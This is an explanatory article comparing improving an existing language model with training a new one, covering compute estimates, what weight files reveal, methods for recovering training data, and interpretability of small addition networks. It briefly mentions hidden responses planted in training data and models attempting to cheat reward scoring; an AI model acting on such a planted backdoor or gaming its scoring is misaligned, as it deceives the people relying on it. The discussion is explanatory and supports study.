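# Reverse engineering and improving a trained AI model, compared with training a new one

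## What a trained model consists of and what its developer keeps

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and turns the result back into text. Training sets most of the numbers in the calculation by adjusting them in many small steps until the output is close to what the developer wants. Some developers keep the finished numbers on their own servers, while others publish them. A model whose numbers are published is usually called an open-weight model, and anyone with a large enough computer can run, study and change it.

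Nobody can tell how the model arrives at an answer, or which texts and settings produced it, just by reading the downloaded file. A person who wants a better model can try to work some of that out and improve the existing one, or can train a new one. The better choice depends a good deal on which materials the person has.

### One prediction, step by step

Training sets the values of the model's weights, or parameters. The architecture is the fixed plan of computation that uses these weights. It specifies the number of layers, their width, and what each layer does with its input. Most current language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. The tokenizer, a smaller part, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each an integer.

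A tokenizer splits the input "The capital of France is" into about five tokens. Each token has an integer that identifies one row in a large table of weights, and that row, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, represents the token from then on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in its experiments. With that vocabulary and 4,096 numbers per row, the table alone holds about 206 million weights.

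The five lists then go through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to later ones, computing for each pair of positions how much to move. This is how information about "capital" and "France" can reach the position of "is". The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a large matrix of weights, pushes most of the negative results to zero or near it, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each part adds its result to the list it received. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If training went well, "Paris" gets a high probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next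 token.

The intermediate values in this calculation are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. Anyone who can run a model can record all of its activations exactly, but that isn't enough to know what any of them represents.

Before training, the weights are random and so are the predictions. In pretraining, the computer runs the calculation on existing text, checks how much probability the actual next token received, and works backwards through the layers to find whether raising or lowering each weight would have increased that probability. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or another exam question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model learns to imitate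 example conversations and also attempts tasks on which a program or another model scores its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

### How much computing the training takes

Two numbers give a fair estimate of the cost of pretraining: the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. In a forward pass, the calculation from input to prediction, each token meets each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice that. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the reason: the computer has to work out how the error depends on the activations and also how it depends on the weights, and each of these takes about as much work as a forward pass. The sum is 6N per token, and for the whole run

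C ≈ 6ND.

A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously would take about 972 days to train the model. By the formula, training it further on 10 million tokens of new text would take 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or seven minutes on the same machine. This difference is a large part of the case for improving an existing model.

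The formula leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. The ratio of that part to the rest is roughly the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, which follows from the fuller expression that Kaplan and colleagues give. For a model with a width of 4,096, it adds about 8 per cent for texts of 4,096 tokens, which is small enough to ignore, but it doubles the total computation at 49,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models need another correction because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, N has to count only the parameters that are active for one token, as it does in *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training.

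Post-training with rewards takes more compute per token, because the model first has to write the answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N for the forward pass that writes each token, 2N for running a reference copy of the model over it, and the usual 6N for the update, for a total of 10N per answer token. The model writes several answers to each prompt.

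### What stays with the developer

None of this includes the experiments that came before the final run, and what the developer learned from them is a large part of what an outsider who has the weights lacks. The training recipe consists of the data, their order and mixture, the settings, the reward tasks and the know-how.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024 whose requirements list the parts of the recipe. They include a full description of the training data, covering where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. They also include the code for data processing and training, with the settings used. The examples given under parameters are checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from key stages of training and the final state of the optimizer,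 a running record that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights and needs to resume where it stopped.

Few developers hand all of this over. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third yearly scoring of AI companies, found them most opaque about training data, training compute, and what happens to their models after release. Developers that publish a model's weights may still withhold other parts. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested existing models against the organization's definition of open source AI, and Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had overly restrictive legal terms, or both. Ten months after the definition came out, the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) still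 criticized many people's use of "open source AI" to mean only open weights.

### Weights and compiled programs

A weight file resembles a compiled program. A programmer writes source code with named variables and perhaps some comments, and a compiler translates it into a binary that a processor can execute but a human can hardly read. The customer gets the binary. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to the binary, the architecture to the machine that executes it, and the activations to the machine's memory. Finding out what a given activation represents is then like finding out what a program keeps at a given place in memory.

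This gives him a reason for hope, because a network's weights, like a program's code, are a finite description of what happens on every input. Nobody could understand a large network or an operating system by trying all possible inputs, since there are far too many, but people do eventually understand operating systems from their code. He also concludes, however, that the work should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

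The comparison with a binary breaks down because a binary comes from source code that somebody wrote, whereas training turns an objective, such as predicting the next token, directly into weights. Olah says in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that there was never anything like source code in between, so someone reverse engineering a network has no lost original to recover. The network may not have a tidy structure to find, either. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons.

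A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Training data access* rejects the comparison for a different reason, arguing that the operations a model performs are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. That is correct, but every instruction in a binary is also exactly defined, and binaries are still hard to read.

### The argument about the preferred form

Open-source rules define source code as the preferred form for modifying a program. Whether weights without data meet that definition is both a practical and a legal question, because it depends on what a person can do with them. The developers of Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, debated the question in 2025. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a proposal by Mo Zhou, would have barred models without their original training data or training program from the main part of the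 archive, but it was withdrawn.

The rationale that Debian published compares a model's training data to emacs.c, a source file of the Emacs text editor, and the training software to a compiler. According to the rationale, someone with only the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on a comparatively small set of data) but cannot change its tokenizer, the length of text it can handle, the way it encodes positions, or its architecture. This is slightly overstated, because people do add tokens to published models and extend the length of text they accept by training them further on their own text. But they cannot make such a change while keeping everything else about the original training the same.

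Chris Wright, chief technology officer of the software company Red Hat, disagrees. He writes that most of the improvements people now make to published models don't use the original data, and that any single item in the data has only a "tenuous and indirect connection" to the model's behaviour. In the Debian discussion, Mahinovs (2025) asked whether data still count as the preferred form if using them takes 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors for a month.

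Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist at Télécom Paris, answered that most changes to big models will start from the weights, but that only someone with the full data and training pipeline can use the most general way of changing a model. That seems right, and it partly supports both sides. In the same debate, Mahinovs proposed a useful test, that a form cannot be the preferred one if the original developer has a better one and keeps it private. Weights alone fail this test whenever the developer goes back to the data for the next model. For example, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that no outsider could have built Meta's Llama 3, a large improvement on Llama 2, from the Llama 2 weights.

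Source code has uses besides modification. Allbery (2025), another Debian developer, points out that he cannot analyse weights to learn how somebody constructed the model. If a developer, or someone who slipped text into the training data, has planted a hidden response to certain prompts, a person with the data can at least search it for the text that caused the response. Without the data, that person faces what Allbery calls a reverse engineering problem, which is far harder.

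### Three meanings of "reverse engineering"

People use the phrase for three different jobs, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

One task is to rebuild the code that runs the weights. A weight file can't run by itself, so somebody has to write a program that puts each array of numbers in its place and applies the right operations in the right order, with the right tokenizer. The names and shapes of the arrays show much of the model's architecture, and serious mistakes in the code are easy to notice because they usually make the model produce gibberish.

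Another is to recover the algorithm that the weights carry out, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field as reverse engineering networks from their learned weights down to algorithms that a human can follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

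The last is to recover the training recipe, which Nobel and colleagues compare to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake. They say that fitting a network is a lossy compression of the training data, and that nobody can reliably recover what the compression discarded.

An outsider can learn almost nothing about a model's algorithm from the code that runs it, because the same code runs any weights of the right shape, including random ones. Knowing the algorithm isn't enough to recover the training recipe either. If a model overuses the word "delve", for example, an outsider can count how often it appears and might even find the weights responsible, but would still have to guess which training texts caused the overuse, because many different collections could have.

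The recipe doesn't give the algorithm either. The developer has the data and the code, but it has to interpret much the same arrays of numbers as everyone else. Even a full recipe won't reproduce the same weights. A post in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* says that nobody rebuilds OLMo or Pythia just to replicate them, since retraining doesn't yield an identical system anyway.

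### Levels of access and routes to a better model

| Access | What it allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sending prompts and reading the answers | ChatGPT, Claude |
| Weights | Running the model privately, recording activations, changing any weight | Llama 2, Mixtral |
| Weights with data, code and intermediate checkpoints | Also searching the data for the origin of a behaviour, comparing stages of training, repeating the training with one thing changed | OLMo, Pythia |

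A developer can let customers modify a model without giving them its weights. OpenAI, for instance, has let customers fine-tune ChatGPT this way, but Nobel and colleagues note that the customers' data must then be stored on OpenAI's servers and that OpenAI decides what the data may contain.

There are four ways to make a better model from an existing one. Editing calculates a change to particular weights and writes it into the file, which takes very little computing but requires access to the weights. Fine-tuning and continued pretraining both train the existing weights further, the first on a small set of examples and the second on a large body of text. Both use about 6N FLOP for each new token, where N is the number of parameters. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is the only one of the four that can draw on a model's abilities when the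 developer releases only the model's answers.

Retraining starts from random weights and takes the full 6ND floating-point operations. It doesn't require access to the old model, but a developer who has the old training recipe can change one part of it and keep the rest. Someone with only the old weights must first devise a recipe.

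## What the weight file reveals about architecture, data and training

A person can quickly work out most of a model's dimensions from the names and shapes (the numbers of rows and columns) of the arrays in its weight file. The functions that the model applies between the arrays take more work to find, and most of the training text isn't in the file in any form.

### Dimensions

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, is a convenient example because OpenAI published its dimensions, so anyone can check what they infer from the file. The table with one row per token is easy to spot because normally only it and the matrix that produces the final scores have a side that long. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, gives the vocabulary as 201,088 tokens. The number of columns in the table is the model's width. Array names usually include a layer number, which for this model's 36 layers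 would normally run from 0 to 35. Each layer also has a small matrix, the router, which scores the layer's sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The router has one output per expert, so 128 here.

The total number of weights is a useful check. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to four of the 128 experts. The other 124 experts in each layer must account for nearly all of the remaining 111.9 billion, which gives

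111.9 × 10⁹ ÷ (36 × 124) ≈ 25 million weights per expert.

The same sum for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with 24 layers and 32 experts, gives 26 million, so OpenAI seems to have used experts of the same size in both. If an expert consists of three square matrices as wide as the model, the width is about 2,900, though someone with the file can simply read it off. (Researchers have even inferred a model's width from its outputs, without the file.)

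Some important numbers can't be read from the shapes of the matrices. The router's shape shows that there are 128 experts, but not that the router chooses four at a time. The attention part splits its work among several heads, and the shape of its matrices gives only the number of heads multiplied by the size of each. A side of 4,096 could mean 32 heads of size 128 or 64 heads of size 64.

### Functions and constants

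The activation function, applied between the two matrices of the feed-forward part, usually has no weights, so it leaves nothing in the file. Normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to keep it in a workable range, leaves a short array for each place the model uses it. The array's shape doesn't show whether it belongs before or after the attention part, and its name may be the only indication.

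Position encoding tells the model where each token is in the text, and the method differs between older and newer models. Raschka explains in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that GPT-2 added a learned list of numbers for each position. These lists form a table in the weight file. Gpt-oss uses rotary encoding, which calculates angles from the position and needs no table. Someone who finds no table in a file can guess that the model calculates its positions, but not which constants it uses.

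A programmer can settle such questions by writing a version of the model for each set of choices, running it on ordinary text and measuring the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The right choices should give the lowest loss. Each test takes very little computation. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, running gpt-oss-120b on 10,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a tenth of a second on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Such a machine could try 10,000 combinations in about 17 minutes.

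A participant in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* proposes finding the activation function by brute force, but thinks a frontier model has too many arrays for this to work on the whole architecture. That worry seems overstated, because the layers mostly repeat one design, so there are far fewer separate choices than arrays. The harder problem is that a search can only find options that somebody has included in it.

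### How a small mistake shows

The same participant suspects that a model with the wrong activation function might still work. Something similar happened with Gemma, an open-weight model that Google published in early 2024. Programmers then rewrote it for several software libraries. Unsloth, a two-person company that makes fine-tuning software, noticed that the losses didn't match the expected values. Its *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) lists eight problems, most of them tiny.

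One was the activation function. Gemma uses GELU, a smooth curve that comes in two forms:

exact: x · Φ(x)

approximate: 0.5x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The exact and approximate curves differ by less than 0.001 everywhere. Google had trained Gemma with the approximate form, but some of the rewritten versions used the exact one. *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* (Han, 2024) describes the exact function as wrong for those weights, even though it is mathematically more accurate.

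Rounding caused similar trouble. Gemma multiplies each token's list of numbers by the square root of the model's width. For a width of 3,072 this is 55.4256, but Google's code stores it as 55.5 because it uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. A programmer who keeps the extra digits gets a slightly different model. The Keras library had the opposite problem of too little precision, because it stored position numbers in bfloat16. Near 8,000 that format can represent only every 32nd whole number, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. It represents whole numbers exactly up to 256, so a test on a short passage would have missed the error.

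Unsloth had Google's own code and technical report to compare with, though even the report had a typo in the conversation format. Someone with only the weights doesn't know what loss the correct program would give, so they can't tell whether a slightly high loss comes from a bug or from the model.

### Weights without code

Gemma also came up in the forum thread about what a thief could do with the weights of an unreleased model. One respondent estimated that getting such a model running would take anywhere between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many novelties the architecture contains. For comparison, the respondent cited Gemma, which took a decent-sized effort even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but the reason for it is sound. A thief could try known options with some computing,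 but would have to do research to reinvent an unknown one, and nobody can say in advance how long that would take.

According to the same answer, the scenario is unrealistic because a thief who can get the weights could probably also get important parts of the code. Another participant agrees. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written list of motives, Banerjee also thinks such a thief has probably taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. He thinks the weights alone reveal the architecture but not much else. The question hardly matters for a published model, because the developer wants people to run it and normally helps them do so.

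### How much training text fits into the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers made the dataset larger, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

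8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 bits = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits = 3.6 GB.

Morris and colleagues compare a model of this size with its 15 trillion training tokens, which they estimate take up around 7 TB on disk. That looks low, since storing the tokens at two bytes each would take 30 TB. Whichever figure is right, the weights can hold only about one bit per 520 tokens. Text is repetitive and compresses well, but even a tenfold reduction from 30 TB would leave 3 TB.

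The bits-per-parameter figure is less certain than the conclusion. The models in the table of random-string results have fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 8 billion is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in a setup with random labels. At any of these values, nearly all of the pretraining text would not fit in the file.

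The best results on recovering training data are for fine-tuning sets, probably in part because such a set can take up less than a gigabyte.

### Recovering fine-tuning data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start from two sets of weights, the base model θ₀ and the fine-tuned model θ₁. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. For any candidate text x, one can calculate the direction u(x) in which training on x would push them. The method, SELECT, searches a large collection of public text for a set B that makes

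Σ u(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over the texts x in B,

as large as possible. It adds texts one at a time and takes account of those already chosen, because the individually best matches tend to be near-copies of one another. It also repeats the calculation at points on the straight line between the two models, as a stand-in for the checkpoints that the developer didn't publish.

To test SELECT, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on classification tasks. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh model on those passages, with labels from the fine-tuned model.

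| Task | Accuracy with random passages | With selected passages | With the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, training on the selected texts lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 when training on the real data.

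The selected texts are useful substitutes, but they hardly resemble the originals. On the news task, a measure of distance between the two datasets fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, whereas the original data would have brought it to about 0.69. The method also requires the base model and the code that runs it, and Morris and colleagues assume the user also knows the optimizer.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same geometry to estimate proportions. It takes sample texts from each possible domain, measures how strongly each domain would pull the base model towards the fine-tuned one, and trains a small network to turn these measurements into shares. The estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per domain for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and by 10.4 for the small version of GPT-2. Assuming equal shares would have given an error of 15.4 points, so the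 GPT-2 result is only a moderate improvement. The user must already know the possible domains, which in these tests were categories such as news topics, and the method has not been tested on large models.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave more specific traces. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model and amplifies the difference as each token is generated. This recovered facts that researchers had planted in the training documents, along with a fictional person nobody had meant to plant. The language model used to write the documents had repeatedly generated that person.

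### Estimating the pretraining mixture

For pretraining, there is usually no earlier model whose weights can be subtracted. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts from the weights alone how much of a model's training data came from each of three sources (Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia). However, its predictor was trained on many models whose mixtures were known, and each model had at most 150,000 parameters.

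*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of training data in much larger models from the text they write, without using the weights. The researchers prompt a model with neutral prompts and sort its text by domain with a classifier. They measure beforehand how often the classifier confuses each domain with each of the others, then solve for the mixture that best explains the classifier's results. With six broad domains, the overlap between the true and estimated mixtures was about 95 per cent for two Llama models and an OLMo model, and 79 per cent for Amber. It fell to 62–66 per cent with 17 domains, and to 30 per cent with 87 programming languages.

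Web text dominates most of these mixtures, so even a guess of 100 per cent web text can score near 95 per cent. For OLMo-2, that guess would have scored 95.5 per cent, the true share of web text in its training data, while the method scored 89. OLMo-3 is a better test, because its mixture is more varied and the researchers fixed all their choices beforehand. The method scored 86 per cent there, against 77 for the all-web guess, but it estimated the share of books at 3.4 per cent when the true figure was 12.6.

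The method also can't distinguish Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, from C4, a filtered version of it. When Luo and colleagues treated them as separate domains, the score for the 7-billion-parameter Llama fell from 95 to 42 per cent. This is a serious gap because anyone who wants the recipe would like to know how the developer filtered the web. Post-training may also distort the estimates.

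The tokenizer also offers evidence about the mixture of training data. A common way to build a tokenizer is to repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, so the order of the merges reflects how common each pair was. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a method that turns each merge into a constraint on the mixture and solves for the proportions that fit best. This method recovers the mixture of the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. For instance, gpt-oss uses an extended version of the tokenizer that OpenAI had built for earlier models.

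### Finding particular texts

The storage limit is an average, and some texts take up far more than that. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. For each of many overlapping 100-token passages, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which is a demanding threshold because it requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token.

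Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers got a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from the model by giving it the book's opening words. This is consistent with the storage limit, since at 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model has room for about 116,000 uncompressed books the length of *The Great Gatsby*. The main test requires a copy of the book, so it is better for confirming a suspected source than for discovering an unknown one.

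The 2025 post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* looks for training sources without starting from a candidate text. It measures the length of each row in gpt-oss's token table, treating the row as a vector. Among non-Latin tokens, many of the longest rows belonged to phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. When asked to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens four times each, gpt-oss and GPT-5, which uses nearly the same tokenizer, translated some correctly every time and others never. A model can't learn the meaning of a token that never appeared in its training text, so a correct translation is decent evidence that the phrase did appear there.

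It is weaker evidence about where the phrase came from. Phrases with more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, did get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.45), but they may also be more common everywhere. Commenters objected that many things affect the length of a row, and that the author had assumed unverified details of OpenAI's training. These objections weaken the inferences about training history drawn from row lengths more than they weaken the translation test.

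A correct answer about training data can be a lucky guess. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters, and one on English. Claude identified the attention head that copies earlier text in all 15 runs, but it answered "English" every time, which was correct for only one of the models. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model already knows which public datasets are popular, so naming the right one doesn't prove that it understood the weights.

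### What is still missing

There seems to be no published method for recovering a large model's exact pretraining mixture or the developer's rules for filtering the text.

The order of training is nearly as hard to determine. *Fresh in memory* (2025) made a little progress by fine-tuning a model on six datasets in turn and finding a direction in the activations along which the datasets lined up in the order of training. The order was still visible after 30 more passes over mixed data. However, the experimenters already knew the six datasets, which someone examining an unfamiliar pretrained model would not. The gpt-oss post notes that words such as "code" and "accordingly" have unusually long rows and suggests that reward training on code came last, but it also offers another explanation.

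Reward tasks are even harder to recover. SELECT and WARP both look for texts on which training would push the weights in the observed direction, but in reward training the model writes its own answers, so there may be no fixed text to find. An outsider can see that a model is good at programming contests without learning which problems the developer used, how it scored them, or which attempts to cheat the scoring it had to prevent.

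Probably no method can recover failed experiments from the weight file. An abandoned run had no direct effect on the published weights, and although its lessons may have shaped the final settings, the file reflects only the settings that were chosen. Someone training a new model may have to pay to repeat the same failures.

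## Reverse engineering a small network completely

A model's weight file contains the whole algorithm the model runs, though it may hold no trace of most of the training text. In principle, anyone with a working copy can recover that algorithm completely, but so far researchers have come close only with very small networks. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write that most current research addresses only parts of this goal, such as finding the components responsible for one feature. The standard example of complete reverse engineering is a network that does addition.

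### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 112, and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

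Judging by its dimensions, the network has about 227,000 weights, and there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add, so it has ample room to memorize answers. At first it did memorize them. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs, and it soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes over the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. To get unseen pairs right, the network had to be doing something other than looking up stored answers.

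It turned out to be adding angles. Picture the numbers from 0 to 112 on a dial, with each number a at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number, the frequency. Moving from one number to the next means moving k positions around the dial. Adding two angles then adds the two numbers, and 113 drops out automatically because it corresponds to k full turns.

The network doesn't store angles, however. It stores the coordinates of points on the circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), in the table that has one row per token. The attention and feed-forward parts combine the coordinates of a and b according to two school identities:

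cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last matrices then compute a score for every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is a weighted sum, which a matrix can compute. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

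Take 100 + 50 with k = 14. The number 100 sits at 140.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.768, 0.640), and 50 sits at 70.1 degrees, with coordinates (0.341, 0.940). The identities give

cos: (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864

sin: (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

This is the point at 210.3 degrees, which is exactly where 37 is on this dial, so 37 scores 1. But 45 is next to it and scores 0.998, close enough for a small error to change the answer. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because numbers that are neighbours on one dial are usually far apart on another. If all five dials count equally, the totals are as follows.

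| Candidate answer | Score with k = 14 alone | Total for all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 21 or 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

The best wrong answers, 21 and 53, now get only about half the score of the right one.

### Checking the formula against the weights

Nanda and colleagues needed evidence that this particular formula describes what happens inside the network. Getting the right sums from it was not enough, since ordinary addition gives them too.

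Some of the evidence came from reading the weights. A Fourier transform splits the table of token coordinates into waves of different frequencies, and only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength. Later parts of the network used five of these. The combined matrix that turns the feed-forward activations into scores has 113 rows and 512 columns, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduce it with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. The activations along those ten directions match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), with between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance explained, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

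The stronger evidence came from intervening on the network's computation. Removing the key frequencies from the scores reduced performance to chance. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the formula alone performed slightly better than the network it came from. The researchers also kept only the part of the feed-forward activations that lies along the ten directions, which halved the loss. Keeping only the rest raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

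The abstract's claim to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm is fair, though some details remain unexplained. Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward part, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and the other 79 are messier. The sum of five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. The unexplained 5 per cent matters little in a network this accurate, but a similar share in a language model could account for a good deal of its behaviour.

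Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers measure how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. The network built the circular algorithm between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat, so its answers alone wouldn't have revealed the change. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, removed the memorized answers.

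All this took a lot of manual work, on a network that its investigators had trained themselves to do a task they had chosen.

### The clock and the pizza

Not every network that learns modular addition uses the algorithm described above. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used that algorithm, which they call the Clock. They then trained a version with constant attention, which passed on the same share of each token whatever the input. This version also reached 100 per cent accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently.

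The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do that, because it multiplies one computed quantity by another, but constant attention can only add. So the second network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network only has to find out which line is nearest. The lines cut the disc into slices, hence the Pizza. Absolute values, which a feed-forward part computes easily, are enough for the rest, thanks to the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The scores come out as

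Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so the network can't use this dial to distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Like the Clock network, it compensates by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with only one circle left and 91.4 per cent with three.

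This factor also makes it possible to tell the two apart from outside, because a Pizza network's confidence is lower when a and b are nearly opposite. On each of the three main circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent despite being the wrong algorithm, so a researcher who had tried only the Clock might have dismissed the remaining quarter as noise.

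The algorithm a network learns depends on details that look unimportant. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism a network kept, from none to all of it. As the amount increased, the learned algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and the switch came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Among those that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Many of these networks had artificially weakened attention, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary transformers. Still, a network chosen at random from the study would probably have used an algorithm that the researchers had not worked out.

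### Several explanations of one network

The Clock and the Pizza explain different networks, and a good enough test can tell them apart. Choosing between explanations of a single network can be harder. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could try every possible explanation, and counted how many passed the usual tests.

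The researchers' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They followed a common strategy of finding a circuit first and interpreting it afterwards. To find circuits, they deleted every possible combination of parts and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

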